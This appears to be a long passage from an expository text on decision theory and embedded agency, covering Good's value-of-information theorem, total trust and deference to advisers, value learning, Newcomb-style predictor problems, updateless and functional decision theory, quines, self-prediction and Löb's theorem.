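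One way to avoid this problem is to say that the agent's evidence is only how the wall looks and smells. The agent already knew that, so looking would teach it nothing and do it no harm. This is the natural view of a computer program, which can't form different beliefs in three rooms that give it identical readings. But a program can still be biased. If it records "the wall is red" instead of "the camera reports red", it becomes certain in all three rooms that the wall is red, and Das shows that looking leaves it worse off in this case too. A robot that stores a self-test result as "the arm is sound" makes the same mistake.

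### When to let another judgement decide

Ann, the agent at the clock and the visitor to the wall all have reason not to let their later selves choose. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Kevin Dorst and four co-authors gave a general condition for letting another body of beliefs decide, whether it belongs to someone else or to oneself tomorrow. They called it total trust. As Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, restate it, an agent totally trusts an adviser if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

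E(X | the adviser expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

If the two share the same utilities, the agent is willing to hand over every possible decision exactly when it totally trusts the adviser.

All three examples fail this test. If Ann supposes she will be 90% sure of tails after seeing heads, she still gives tails a probability of one half. If the agent at the clock supposes a glance will leave it at least 60% sure of "even", it can infer that the hand is at an odd position. The visitor knows it will be at least 99.4% sure of red sandalwood, but is only 99% sure now.

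Total trust is less demanding than condition M, because it allows an adviser to be too cautious. The following example is adapted from Herrmann and colleagues. The robot is 50% sure that its arm is sound. If the arm is sound, a diagnostic routine will be 80% sure that it is sound, and if the arm is faulty, the routine will be 90% sure that it is faulty. On learning that the routine was 80% sure the arm was sound, the robot could infer that it certainly was, whereas M requires the robot to be 80% sure. The robot should still let the routine decide, because the routine always guesses correctly. If a correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, the routine scores 1, while the robot's own guess has an expected score of 0.

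Logical inductors come to satisfy a similar one-sided condition for trusting their own later beliefs. For agents that rely on formal proof, the Löbian obstacle limits how far they can trust their own reasoning.

Total trust concerns beliefs, but the compulsive loser's beliefs were fine. Herrmann and colleagues extend the analysis to differences in values. They assume an adviser that is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, and a sufficiently rich set of possible acts. The agent is then willing to hand over every decision only if the adviser shares every strict preference the agent would have on learning exactly what the adviser believes and wants, a condition few advisers will meet.

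For a single kind of decision, the agent can weigh what the adviser knows against how the adviser's preferences differ from its own. In one example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so opening it is worth 2 to her on average. Bob peeks and learns one amount the box does not hold. If he wanted what Alice wants, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But he either overrates opening the box by 4 or underrates it by 3, with equal probability, so his choices earn her only 1.92. Since this is less than 2, she should open the box herself. The calculation would be the same if Bob were Alice after a peek that also changed her preferences.

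An adviser may also have better options than the agent. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice has access to three boxes that are worth 0.67 on average if she opens only the good ones. Bob would choose exactly as she does, but he has access to five boxes, which are worth 1.90 on average. Alice should let him act for her as long as he charges less than 1.23. The model treats both parties as expected-utility maximizers, which they acknowledge is rarely true of real AI systems.

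### Being told that one's reasoning is unreliable

An agent can also keep the decision and receive a warning about itself. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, imagines an AI agent that reads a software library's source code and correctly infers that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without identifying any error. The part of the agent that assesses whether its conclusions are justified accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion. It is now epistemically akratic, which means it believes something while also believing that the belief is unjustified.

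The obvious remedy is a veto, under which the agent drops any conclusion that fails its self-assessment. To see when this works, Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have failed. Of these, 900 are ill-founded, and the other 100 are well-founded but failed because the self-assessment was misleading. The agent scores 1 for keeping a well-founded conclusion, −1 for keeping an ill-founded one, and 0 for dropping either kind.

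An agent that can't tell its well-founded conclusions from its ill-founded ones has to keep all thousand or drop them all. But suppose the process that decides which to keep can use an internal signal, perhaps a level of confidence, that is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones.

| Policy | Needs the signal? | Well-founded kept | Ill-founded kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
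| Drop every conclusion | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | No | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | Yes | 95 | 45 | +50 |

The agent should heed every warning if it lacks the signal, but with the signal it does better by keeping 140 of the conclusions. Ill-founded conclusions outnumber well-founded ones by nine to one, so this is justified only if the signal is more than nine times as common among well-founded conclusions as among ill-founded ones. Here it is 19 times as common.

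Now suppose that the self-assessment can't use the signal but has a check of its own. In Agolli's figures, it judges 920 of the thousand conclusions correctly. Of the 140 that the agent keeps, the self-assessment approves 39, of which 38 are well-founded, and rejects 101, of which 57 are well-founded. A veto would remove those 101 and lower the score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is right 92% of the time overall, but it is wrong about most of the conclusions that a veto would remove. The signal is present in those cases, and the signal is usually right.

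The rejections are still useful as a guide to what to check. Suppose the agent also reports the conclusions it keeps, with the same scoring for reports, and can check a conclusion before reporting it and withhold it if it is ill-founded. Each check lowers the total score by 0.2. Reporting all 140 conclusions unchecked gives a total of 100, and checking all of them gives 117. Checking only the 101 that the self-assessment rejects gives 123.8. Used this way, the self-assessment is worth 6.8 to the agent, although using it as a veto would lower the score by 13.

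In other agents, the self-assessment is more trustworthy than the conclusion it rejects. Agolli describes an auditing program that concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-assessment rightly rejects the conclusion, but the program keeps it anyway. The conflict alone does not distinguish this program from the one that found the vulnerability. Agolli therefore proposes that a negative self-assessment should always prompt scrutiny, but should force an agent to drop a conclusion only if there is evidence that doing so improves its judgement when the self-assessment and the conclusion disagree.

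Nobody has shown that a real system is built like this. Agolli cites a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues, who trained classifiers on the internal states of language models. For one model and dataset, the classifier scored 0.85 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's own assessments scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model evidently contained information about its errors that its self-assessments left out. But the study measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and Agolli's argument also depends on the model using the signal when something challenges its conclusion.

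### Finding out what one values

Good's theorem assumes a fixed utility function, so it doesn't cover an agent that is unsure what it wants. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar theorem for such agents. The paper models thinking about one's values as dividing an option into more specific versions and working out how much one values each.

The woman choosing between careers values law at 6 and teaching at 5, but has not thought about the difference between corporate law and legal aid. She expects that on reflection one of these kinds of law will turn out to be worth 8 to her and the other 4, but she doesn't know which. If she commits to law now and is equally likely to end up in either, she can expect 6, whereas if she thinks first, she can choose the one worth 8.

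In general, let an act A have two more specific versions that the agent will come to value at u₁ and u₂, and let q be the probability, given A, of the first version. The theorem has two main assumptions. The agent's present valuation of A must equal its expected valuation after reflection:

U(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]

The agent must also think that u₁ and u₂ might differ. If they do, and both weights are positive, the larger is greater than their weighted average. The expected value of the better version is therefore greater than U(A), and if A was the agent's best option, free reflection has strictly positive value.

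This conclusion is stronger than Good's theorem, which implies only that information won't hurt. It holds only if the agent can choose either version of the act. If the law firm decided which department the woman joined, thinking about the difference would not help her.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem measures the gain by the agent's later values. Suppose that corporate law and legal aid are equally good by the woman's own standards, and that reflection arbitrarily makes her enthusiastic about one and unenthusiastic about the other. Her average valuation is still 6, so the first assumption holds, and the formula still gives a gain of 2. But she has gained nothing by her present values. To exclude this case, we would need a counterpart of condition M for values, which would require her to value corporate law at 8 now, on the supposition that she will later value it at 8. London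 and Mohseni consider reflection that spells out commitments the agent already has, and they set aside experiences that transform its preferences. An agent that can't tell which of the two it is about to undergo is in a position like that of Ulysses.

Reflection usually takes time and effort. London and Mohseni show that if each round takes the same time and effort, and the expected gain from each round is smaller than the last and shrinks towards zero, the agent should continue for as long as the next round's expected gain is worth the time and effort.

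Reflection may also resolve a conflict between values without the agent having to weigh them. Someone torn between honesty and compassion might find that telling a friend a painful truth is more honest but keeping quiet is more compassionate. By considering different ways of telling the truth, they may find one that is better than silence on both counts. London and Mohseni prove that this has a positive probability if the agent's uncertainty allows for such an option. This result is much weaker than their theorem for a single scale of value.

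London and Mohseni extend the theorem to situations with two parties. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, either player can divide one of their acts into two versions. If the players might turn out to prefer the same version, the best equilibrium of the new game has a higher expected total payoff than the old game. This can happen in a negotiation but not in chess, where the rules fix the payoffs. They imagine an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. Splitting it gives each of them half of what they want. If they first work out why they want it, they may find that the arborist needs only the seeds and the baker only the rind, so each can have everything they want. If both turn out to want the rind, they are no better off.

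## Information that depends on how one would respond to it

An agent that completely trusts its later judgement can still have reason to refuse a free observation if what it would see depends on what it would do after seeing it. In Skyrms's example, the experimenter in Newcomb's problem offers the agent a look inside the opaque box before choosing, and adds that the predictor is just as accurate about people who receive this offer.

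With a 90% accurate predictor, an EDT agent refuses to look. After looking, it would take both boxes, and the predictor has probably foreseen this. The agent therefore expects $101,000 if it looks, compared with $900,000 if it takes one box without looking.

An EDT agent is willing to pay to remain ignorant here. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) do not consider this a strong objection to EDT, because the payment prevents a later choice that the agent already regards as a mistake.

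They are more troubled by a case in which an EDT agent pays to spoil a signal that no later choice depends on. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John (heads) or torture him (tails). In each of two rounds, a lamp in his cell flashes the right colour (green for heads, red for tails) with probability 90%. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. He then forgets the round, and he knows that he will decide the same way whenever he sees red.

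If John is someone who refuses to pay, a red flash makes torture 90% likely. If he is someone who pays, either the first flash was red, which makes torture 90% likely, or the first was green and he is now seeing the second, which makes it 50% likely. He can't tell which, so his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. He therefore pays under EDT, although the money affects neither the coin nor anything he will do later. The argument depends on a disputed view about how people who have lost track of time should weigh evidence. On a rival view, John learns only that he sees red at least once, and then paying isn't even evidence that torture is less likely.

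In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent has no reason to refuse to look, since it takes both boxes whether or not it looks. More generally, a CDT agent gives each state the same probability whichever act it is considering, so every row of Good's table has the same column weights, and Good's proof holds under Skyrms's conditions.

Even so, a CDT agent may do well to avoid information if a predictor has acted on a prediction of whether the agent would look. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent can look out of the window to see whether it is raining before it chooses between a black box and a white box. If the predictor expected it to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box is empty. Otherwise, the white box holds $2 and the black box is empty. The agent gives each prediction a probability of one half. Without looking, it takes the white box and expects $1. Looking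 would convince it that the predictor expected it to look, so it would take the black box, which it values at only 50 cents before looking.

In another example, a psychologist works out which of two boxes the agent would pick without any information, and puts $1 in that box. The agent gets the dollar if it picks without reading anything. If it first reads a bystander's note that is 90% likely to be right about where the dollar is, it will follow the note and expect only 90 cents.

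### The step in Good's proof that fails

Let V(a, z) be the expected utility of act a when the observation is, or would have been, z. For Newcomb's problem, the values and an EDT agent's probabilities are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Value of taking both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Probability if the agent takes one box unseen | 0.9 | 0.1 |
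| Probability if the agent looks | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An EDT agent that chooses without looking weights the columns by their probabilities given the act, so its best act is worth

maxₐ Σ_z P(z | a) V(a, z)

If it looks and then chooses the best act in each column, it expects

Σ_z P(z | look) maxₐ V(a, z)

Let a* be the best act without looking. In each column, the largest value is at least V(a*, z), so looking is worth at least Σ_z P(z | look) V(a*, z). Good's proof requires this sum to equal the value of choosing a* without looking, which is Σ_z P(z | a*) V(a*, z). The two are equal if P(z | look) = P(z | a*) for every z. If the act is evidence about what the agent would see, these probabilities can differ, and looking can be worth less than not looking.

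In Newcomb's problem they differ a great deal. If the box were still full with probability 0.9 after the agent decided to look, looking would be worth 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000, which includes the $1,000 gained by taking the second box. But the probability falls to 0.1 when the agent decides to look, which costs it $800,000.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds that the act must be worth the same whether or not the agent knows the answer, a condition that the crime novel example does not meet.

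### Observations that respond to a policy

In transparent Newcomb, both boxes are transparent, so the agent always sees what is inside. The agent's policy determines what it does given what it sees, but what it sees depends on a prediction of what it does. To calculate what a policy is worth, we need a probability for each observation that is consistent with both of these dependencies.

Let f be a function that takes the probabilities of the agent's acts and gives the probabilities of what it will observe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) supplies a convenient example. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability

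p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

With α = 0.9, this is 0.8p + 0.1. Consider an agent that takes one box if it sees a million and both if it doesn't. If the box is full with probability q, the agent takes one box with probability q, so q = 0.8q + 0.1, which gives q = 0.5. This value is called a fixed point because the function returns it unchanged.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a solution exists for any policy if f is continuous and the number of possible observations is finite. The policy turns a distribution over observations into a distribution over acts, and f turns that back into a distribution over observations. The combined function is continuous and maps the set of distributions over observations to itself, so it leaves at least one distribution unchanged.

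There are four policies that do not randomize:

| Policy | Probability that the box is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever it sees | 0.9 | $900,000 |
| Take one if full, both if empty | 0.5 | $500,500 |
| Take both if full, one if empty | 0.5 | $500,500 |
| Take both whatever it sees | 0.1 | $101,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more after either observation, so both CDT and EDT agents do it, and this policy has the lowest expected payoff. In general, the comparison is between

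Σ_z P_max(z) maxₐ V(a, z) and maxₐ Σ_z Pₐ(z) V(a, z)

where P_max is the distribution produced by always choosing the best act after looking, and Pₐ is the distribution produced by always choosing a. The agent on the left does at least as well after every observation, but may be less likely to make the observations that go with high payoffs.

The infra-Bayesian paper tests a learning agent, designed to be robust in the worst case, against this predictor in ordinary Newcomb, with the opaque box closed and $1 in the transparent one. The agent found the optimal policy at every accuracy tested. However, it knew the rewards fully and had a world model built for such problems. The experiment therefore shows that software can choose well against a predictor that reads its policy, but not that it can discover such a predictor unaided.

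### The hitchhiker and the blackmailer

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is stranded in a desert. A driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 once they arrive, though nothing will force him to. Suppose her predictions are right 90% of the time and he values his life at $1,000,000. If his policy is to pay, his expected value is 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100. If his policy is to refuse, it is 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

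Once he sees that he is in town, though, he is already safe, and paying costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing. An agent following either EDT or CDT keeps the money, so the driver usually leaves such an agent in the desert.

To find the value of seeing the town, suppose instead that he has to authorize the payment without knowing where he is, and that it goes through only if he is in town. Under EDT he authorizes it, because doing so is good evidence that the driver picked him up. Seeing the town therefore costs him $799,100. Under CDT he refuses even without seeing the town, because the driver has already made her decision. The information is worth nothing to him, as Good's theorem allows, but he expects only $100,000 whether or not he sees the town. He would have done much better to bind himself to pay before the driver saw his face.

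XOR blackmail is a problem only for EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein credit it to Soares and Fallenstein (2015). Suppose a house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict the owner perfectly. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either the house has termites or the owner would pay on getting the letter, but not both.

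An owner who would pay gets the letter only if the house is sound, and one who would refuse gets it only if there are termites. An EDT agent that reads the letter treats paying as strong evidence that the house is sound, so it pays. Its expected loss is $10,000 from termites plus 0.99 × $1,000 in blackmail, or $10,990. An owner who refuses has an expected loss of only $10,000. The EDT agent would therefore pay up to $990 to have its post thrown away unread. A CDT agent can read the letter safely, because it knows that paying has no effect on termites and so refuses to pay.

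### Predictions that the agent hears

A predictor can also influence an agent by telling the agent what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the predictor's power then depends on how the agent would respond to each possible announcement. Suppose an agent has to go left or right, and the predictor will only announce a prediction that will come true.

If the agent would do whatever the forecaster predicted, either announcement would come true, so the forecaster can choose where the agent goes. If the agent would do the opposite, neither would come true, and the forecaster must stay silent. If the agent would go left regardless, the forecaster can announce only "left". The agent can therefore protect itself by choosing its responses in advance, but it loses that protection if it does what seems best after each announcement.

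The box in transparent Newcomb is an announcement of this kind. With a perfect predictor, f(p) = p, so the equation for an agent that takes one box if and only if the box is full is q = q. Every probability is a solution, so the agent's policy does not determine whether it leaves with $1,000 or $1,000,000. For an agent that takes one box if and only if the box is empty, the equation is q = 1 − q, and the only solution is one half. The predictor then predicts one-boxing as often as the agent does it, but every individual prediction is wrong. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that consistent probabilities exist, but not that individual predictions can be accurate.

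### Keeping a card secret

Information can be harmful in the same way even when nobody announces predictions or makes threats. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and can show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if it is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he believes it is high with probability b, his expected loss is (1 − b)p² + b(1 − p)², which is smallest at p = b, so he should state what he believes.

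Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, so if she would show a low card, he can infer that a hidden card is high.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show a card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If Alice's policy is to show low cards, she saves 25 cents when her card is low and loses an extra 75 cents when it is high. No policy does better than never showing a card. If Bob reasons correctly, his probability p averages one half over the two cards, so Alice's expected loss is 1/4 plus the variance of p. Anything Bob learns about the card increases that variance. Alice's loss is convex in p, like the robot's curve φ in the argument for Good's theorem, but here Bob gets the information and the curve measures what Alice loses.

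If Alice does what looks best after seeing her card, she would do better not to see it. If the dealer could leave it face down and Bob would know she hadn't looked, she would keep it hidden and expect to lose 25 cents instead of 50. She should therefore be willing to pay the dealer up to 25 cents to do this. London and Mohseni note that Good's guarantee can fail in games like this, where an agent's acts are not independent of the states that determine its payoff.

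### Choosing a policy before looking

Alice could also look at the card and still keep it hidden, as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends. A UDT agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and uses its observations only to find out which part of that policy applies.

UDT goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which is about what the source code of an AI should be. The code receives a string X containing all the AI's memories and sensory data, and returns an output. Dai's agent considers every program in which its code might be running, and how each would turn out if the code returned a given output on X. It keeps programs that are inconsistent with X, because another part of such a program may contain a prediction of what the code would do on X.

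In a version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out, the agent compares complete policies. For each rule f that maps inputs to outputs, it calculates

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

where E is a possible history of all the programs it cares about, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the best rule f* and returns f*(X).

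Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is perfect. An agent that would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that would refuse always keeps its $100. A UDT agent therefore pays when the coin lands heads, although it knows it will get nothing in return.

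UDT agents still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, and before each draw it states the probability that the next ball will be red. Under the scoring rule Dai uses, the best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, as an ordinary Bayesian would. The draws do not depend on the agent's policy, so the agent loses nothing by using everything it has seen.

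For a UDT agent, Good's conclusion holds again in a modified form. Being able to look adds policies and leaves the old ones available, including "take one box whatever is inside". If the world responds to what the agent would do but not to the looking itself, the best policy with a free look is at least as good as the best one without it. A UDT agent can accept Skyrms's offer, look into the box, and still expect $900,000 by taking only one box. In the rain example, the predictor responds to the looking itself, so the agent should still stay away from the window.

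### Knowingly taking the worse option

The obvious objection to UDT is that it sometimes requires an agent to choose an outcome it knows to be worse. *On Functional Decision Theory* makes this objection to a closely related theory, functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure had a different output. In transparent Newcomb, an FDT agent takes only one box and leaves behind $1,000 that it can see. According to the objection, this is irrational because taking both boxes is guaranteed to get the agent $1,000 more, even if people who take one box tend to be rich.

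*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a case with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right, and can see a bomb in Left. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take Right, and would have left the box empty if it had expected the agent to take Left. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect. According to FDT, the agent should take Left, even though it will burn to death.

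Suppose that taking Right costs $100. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left is a good one, because it saves $100 almost every time and carries only a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of a horrible death. Defenders reply that an agent that really had this policy would almost certainly never see a bomb. But this agent does see one, so defenders are asking it to die for a policy that has already failed.

Defenders of FDT also argue that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent overall, and people who take one box in transparent Newcomb usually leave with a million dollars. Isaacs and Levinstein mention a similar view, Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010), under which, roughly, an agent should do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the start of its life, before anyone made any predictions.

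Both sides can agree on the arithmetic and, as in the original Newcomb's problem, that it is rational to adopt the best policy before the predictor makes its prediction. They disagree about what an agent should do if it never made a commitment and has just seen the bomb. To show that this agent should take Left, a defender of UDT needs the further premise that rationality applies to policies and not to single acts. That premise is attractive in the hitchhiker case but hard to accept in the bomb case.

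### Situations the earlier self did not foresee

Demski and Garrabrant point out that, even if one accepts the premise, UDT works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation it might face. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions.

A comment below Dai's post suggests that an agent could imagine its creator had unlimited time and computing power to draw up a table with the best output for every possible input. The agent then has to work out only the entry for the input it has received, so it does not need to store a huge table. This does not help with a possibility that the creator's beliefs left out.

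Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that when an agent thinks of a new possibility, it should work out what probability it should have assigned to that possibility at the start. Among the policies consistent with what it has already done, it should then follow the one that would have been best by those revised probabilities. Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent doesn't condition its starting probabilities on what it has seen.

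They illustrate the proposal with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. One driver predicts the other perfectly and moves first. If the second driver would keep going no matter what, the predictor swerves and the second driver gets 0. If she would swerve when the predictor keeps going, the predictor keeps going and she gets −1. Her best policy is therefore to keep going no matter what, even though a crash would give her −10.

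Now the predictor keeps going anyway, which she had thought impossible, and she will crash if she sticks to her original policy. It occurs to her that some predictors may be "crazy" and never swerve. If c is the probability she should have given at the start to the predictor being crazy, a policy of always keeping going is worth −10c and a policy of swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve when c is above 1/10.

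This flexibility also makes her easier to exploit. A normal predictor can foresee that a dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares her, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that in general no rule can both follow the policy that is best under the revised probabilities and avoid this kind of exploitation. They think following the best policy matters more. They also worry that advanced AI systems will have an incentive to commit before their rivals do, and so with the least time to think about what could go wrong.

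Thinking can harm an agent in the same way as looking. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the parity of the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that has not computed the digit gives each parity a probability of one half, and would agree to pay if the digit is odd in return for $10,000 if it is even. If it first computes the digit, finds that it is odd and reasons from there, it will refuse to pay. It could compute the digit and still act on its earlier probabilities, as it would with a coin. But an agent cannot set aside everything it has ever worked out, because it needs some mathematics to compare policies at all. Demski and Garrabrant list how to combine UDT with logical uncertainty as an open problem.

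## What a program can know about its own code and reliability

An agent could easily trust its later judgement if it could predict what it will conclude and be sure that the conclusion will be right. A program's code and input determine everything it will do, but the program can have its complete code without knowing what that code will output. Even if it knows the output, it may not know that its conclusions are true. The robot, for example, could know that its software will report "the arm is sound" and still doubt the report.

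### A program that contains its own source

It is not obvious that a program can even hold its own code. The code would seem to need a copy of itself inside it, which would need another copy, and so on. Programs called quines avoid this regress. *Löb's Theorem*, a paper on self-reference in programming languages, gives one in Python:

```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The first line stores a template, which is the text of the whole program with a hole (written `%s`) where the template itself should be. In the second line, `repr(T)` produces a copy of the template in quotation marks, and the `%` operator puts that copy into the hole. The program prints exactly the two lines above. It needs only one copy of the template because it uses it twice, as the pattern for the output and as the text that fills the hole.

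Once a program has its own source, it can also, for example, search it for bugs or prove theorems about it. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* uses quining for an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that doing so will achieve its goal. The proof involves the agent's own code, because "this agent takes the action" is a statement about that code.

A Python program can also read its code from the file it is stored in, but then it has to rely on that being the right file. A quine can reproduce its own code without reading a file. Either way, the program learns only what its code is, and a damaged processor may not run that code correctly.

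### Running oneself ahead of time

Quines show that MIRI's remark about an agent not fitting inside its own head needs qualifying, but the remark is true of an exact picture of the agent's memory. If the agent has n bits of memory and reserves k of them for a model of the whole, the memory can be in 2ⁿ states but the model in only 2ᵏ. When k is less than n, some different memory states must therefore share a model.

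A program's source code and input are a compressed description of its run, and they might take up only a few kilobytes even if the program goes on to fill a large disk. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent could know the true physics and starting conditions of its world in this compressed form and still be able to infer the consequences only roughly.

A program that has a description of itself still needs time to work out what it will do. It cannot simulate itself step by step on its current input, read off the simulated output and then act. If the whole process took N steps, the simulation alone would take at least N, leaving no steps to read the result and act. A program that tried would never act, because the simulated copy would start a simulation of its own, and so on without end. The same loop occurs when two agents each run the other's code to see what the other will do.

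There are other ways to predict an output. If a program's last line returns "call for help" whatever happened earlier, the program can prove that this will be its output, as long as it can prove that it will reach that line. It can also simulate a simpler version of itself, though that version's output may be different. A faster computer can run the full simulation and finish before the program does, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem might.

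### Forecasts that make themselves false

Even a fast forecaster can fail if the program it is forecasting can read the forecast. Suppose F is a program that reads the code of any program that must choose between lifting and calling for help. F always finishes, and it always forecasts one of the two. Now let the robot run the following program, D:

1. Obtain D's own source code by quining.
2. Run F on it.
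3. If F forecasts "lift", call for help. If F forecasts "call for help", lift.

F is wrong about D, whichever forecast it makes. This is a diagonal argument, with the same structure as Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. A better forecaster, G, might be right about D, since D consults F and not G. But G would be wrong about a version of D that consults G. So for any particular program, there may be a forecaster that is right about it, but no forecaster can be right about every program, including those that consult it.

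The road builders who set out to disprove the map behave like D. The map could still be accurate if the mapmaker hid it from them or drew it after they had finished. An agent that forecasts its own act has a harder problem, because it would have to hide the forecast from itself.

Few agents try to defy forecasts, but the same problem arises when a forecast changes which action is best, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. Reflective oracles handle such cases by randomizing their answers.

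### Löb's theorem

An agent that cannot predict its conclusions might still be able to know that they will be true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far an agent can know this if it reasons by formal proof.

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Examples are Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard theory of sets. Write □P for "T proves P". A proof is a finite string of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so T can express □P as a statement about numbers. The statement □P → P then means "if T proves P, then P is true." Löb's theorem is:

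if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can also prove this fact about itself, which in symbols is □(□P → P) → □P.

We would like a reliable theory T to prove □P → P for every P, including statements it has not yet settled. Löb's theorem rules this out because, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out, T can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. T can prove this only if it also proves that 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

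The proof of Löb's theorem adapts a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose it is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what the sentence says, so it is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

Formal theories avoid this paradox because they cannot define truth for their own sentences. They can define provability, however, and a version of the quine trick gives a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P", or □S → P. The proof needs three facts about T:

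- if T proves A, then T proves □A;
- T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B;
- T proves □A → □□A.

Now suppose that T proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Assume □S. Since S is equivalent to □S → P, this gives □(□S → P).
2. By the third fact, □S also gives □□S.
3. By the second fact, these two results give □P.
4. Since □P → P, it follows that P.
5. So □S → P, without any assumption about S. But this is S, so T has proved S.
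6. By the first fact, T proves □S.
7. Steps 5 and 6 together give P.

The same limit applies to programming languages. In a standard correspondence between logic and programming, a statement is a type of data, and a proof of it is a program that produces data of that type. A proof of □P → P is then an interpreter, a program that takes another program's source code and produces what that program would produce. *Löb's Theorem* concludes that if Löb's theorem holds for a language in which every program finishes, that language cannot contain an interpreter for itself. Python can have one, but it also allows programs that loop forever.

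The same problem can arise outside arithmetic, because the three facts are also common assumptions about knowledge and belief. The third, for example, becomes "if you know something, you know that you know it." *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences like S. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics, so the paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

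A theory can still prove that parts of itself are consistent. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, and it can prove that each finite set of them is consistent. Every proof in ZFC uses only finitely many axioms, so ZFC can prove that the axioms used in that proof are consistent. But it cannot prove that all its axioms together are consistent.

Löb's theorem can also be useful to an agent. Suppose two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of P, both programs will find one and cooperate, which makes P true. T proves this implication, □P → P, from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. Both programs therefore cooperate if they have enough time to search, even if their source code differs.

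### Knowing one's code or knowing that one is right

An idealized machine that knows arithmetic and can reflect on its own knowledge cannot know both exactly which program it is and that everything it knows is true.

A machine that knows only truths cannot know both which program it is and that everything it knows is true. If it knows that it is program number n, it can translate "I know φ" into "program n outputs φ", a statement of arithmetic that plays the role of □φ in Löb's theorem. If it also knows that whatever it knows is true, then it knows □φ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem it then "knows" every φ, including 0 = 1, so not everything it knows is true.

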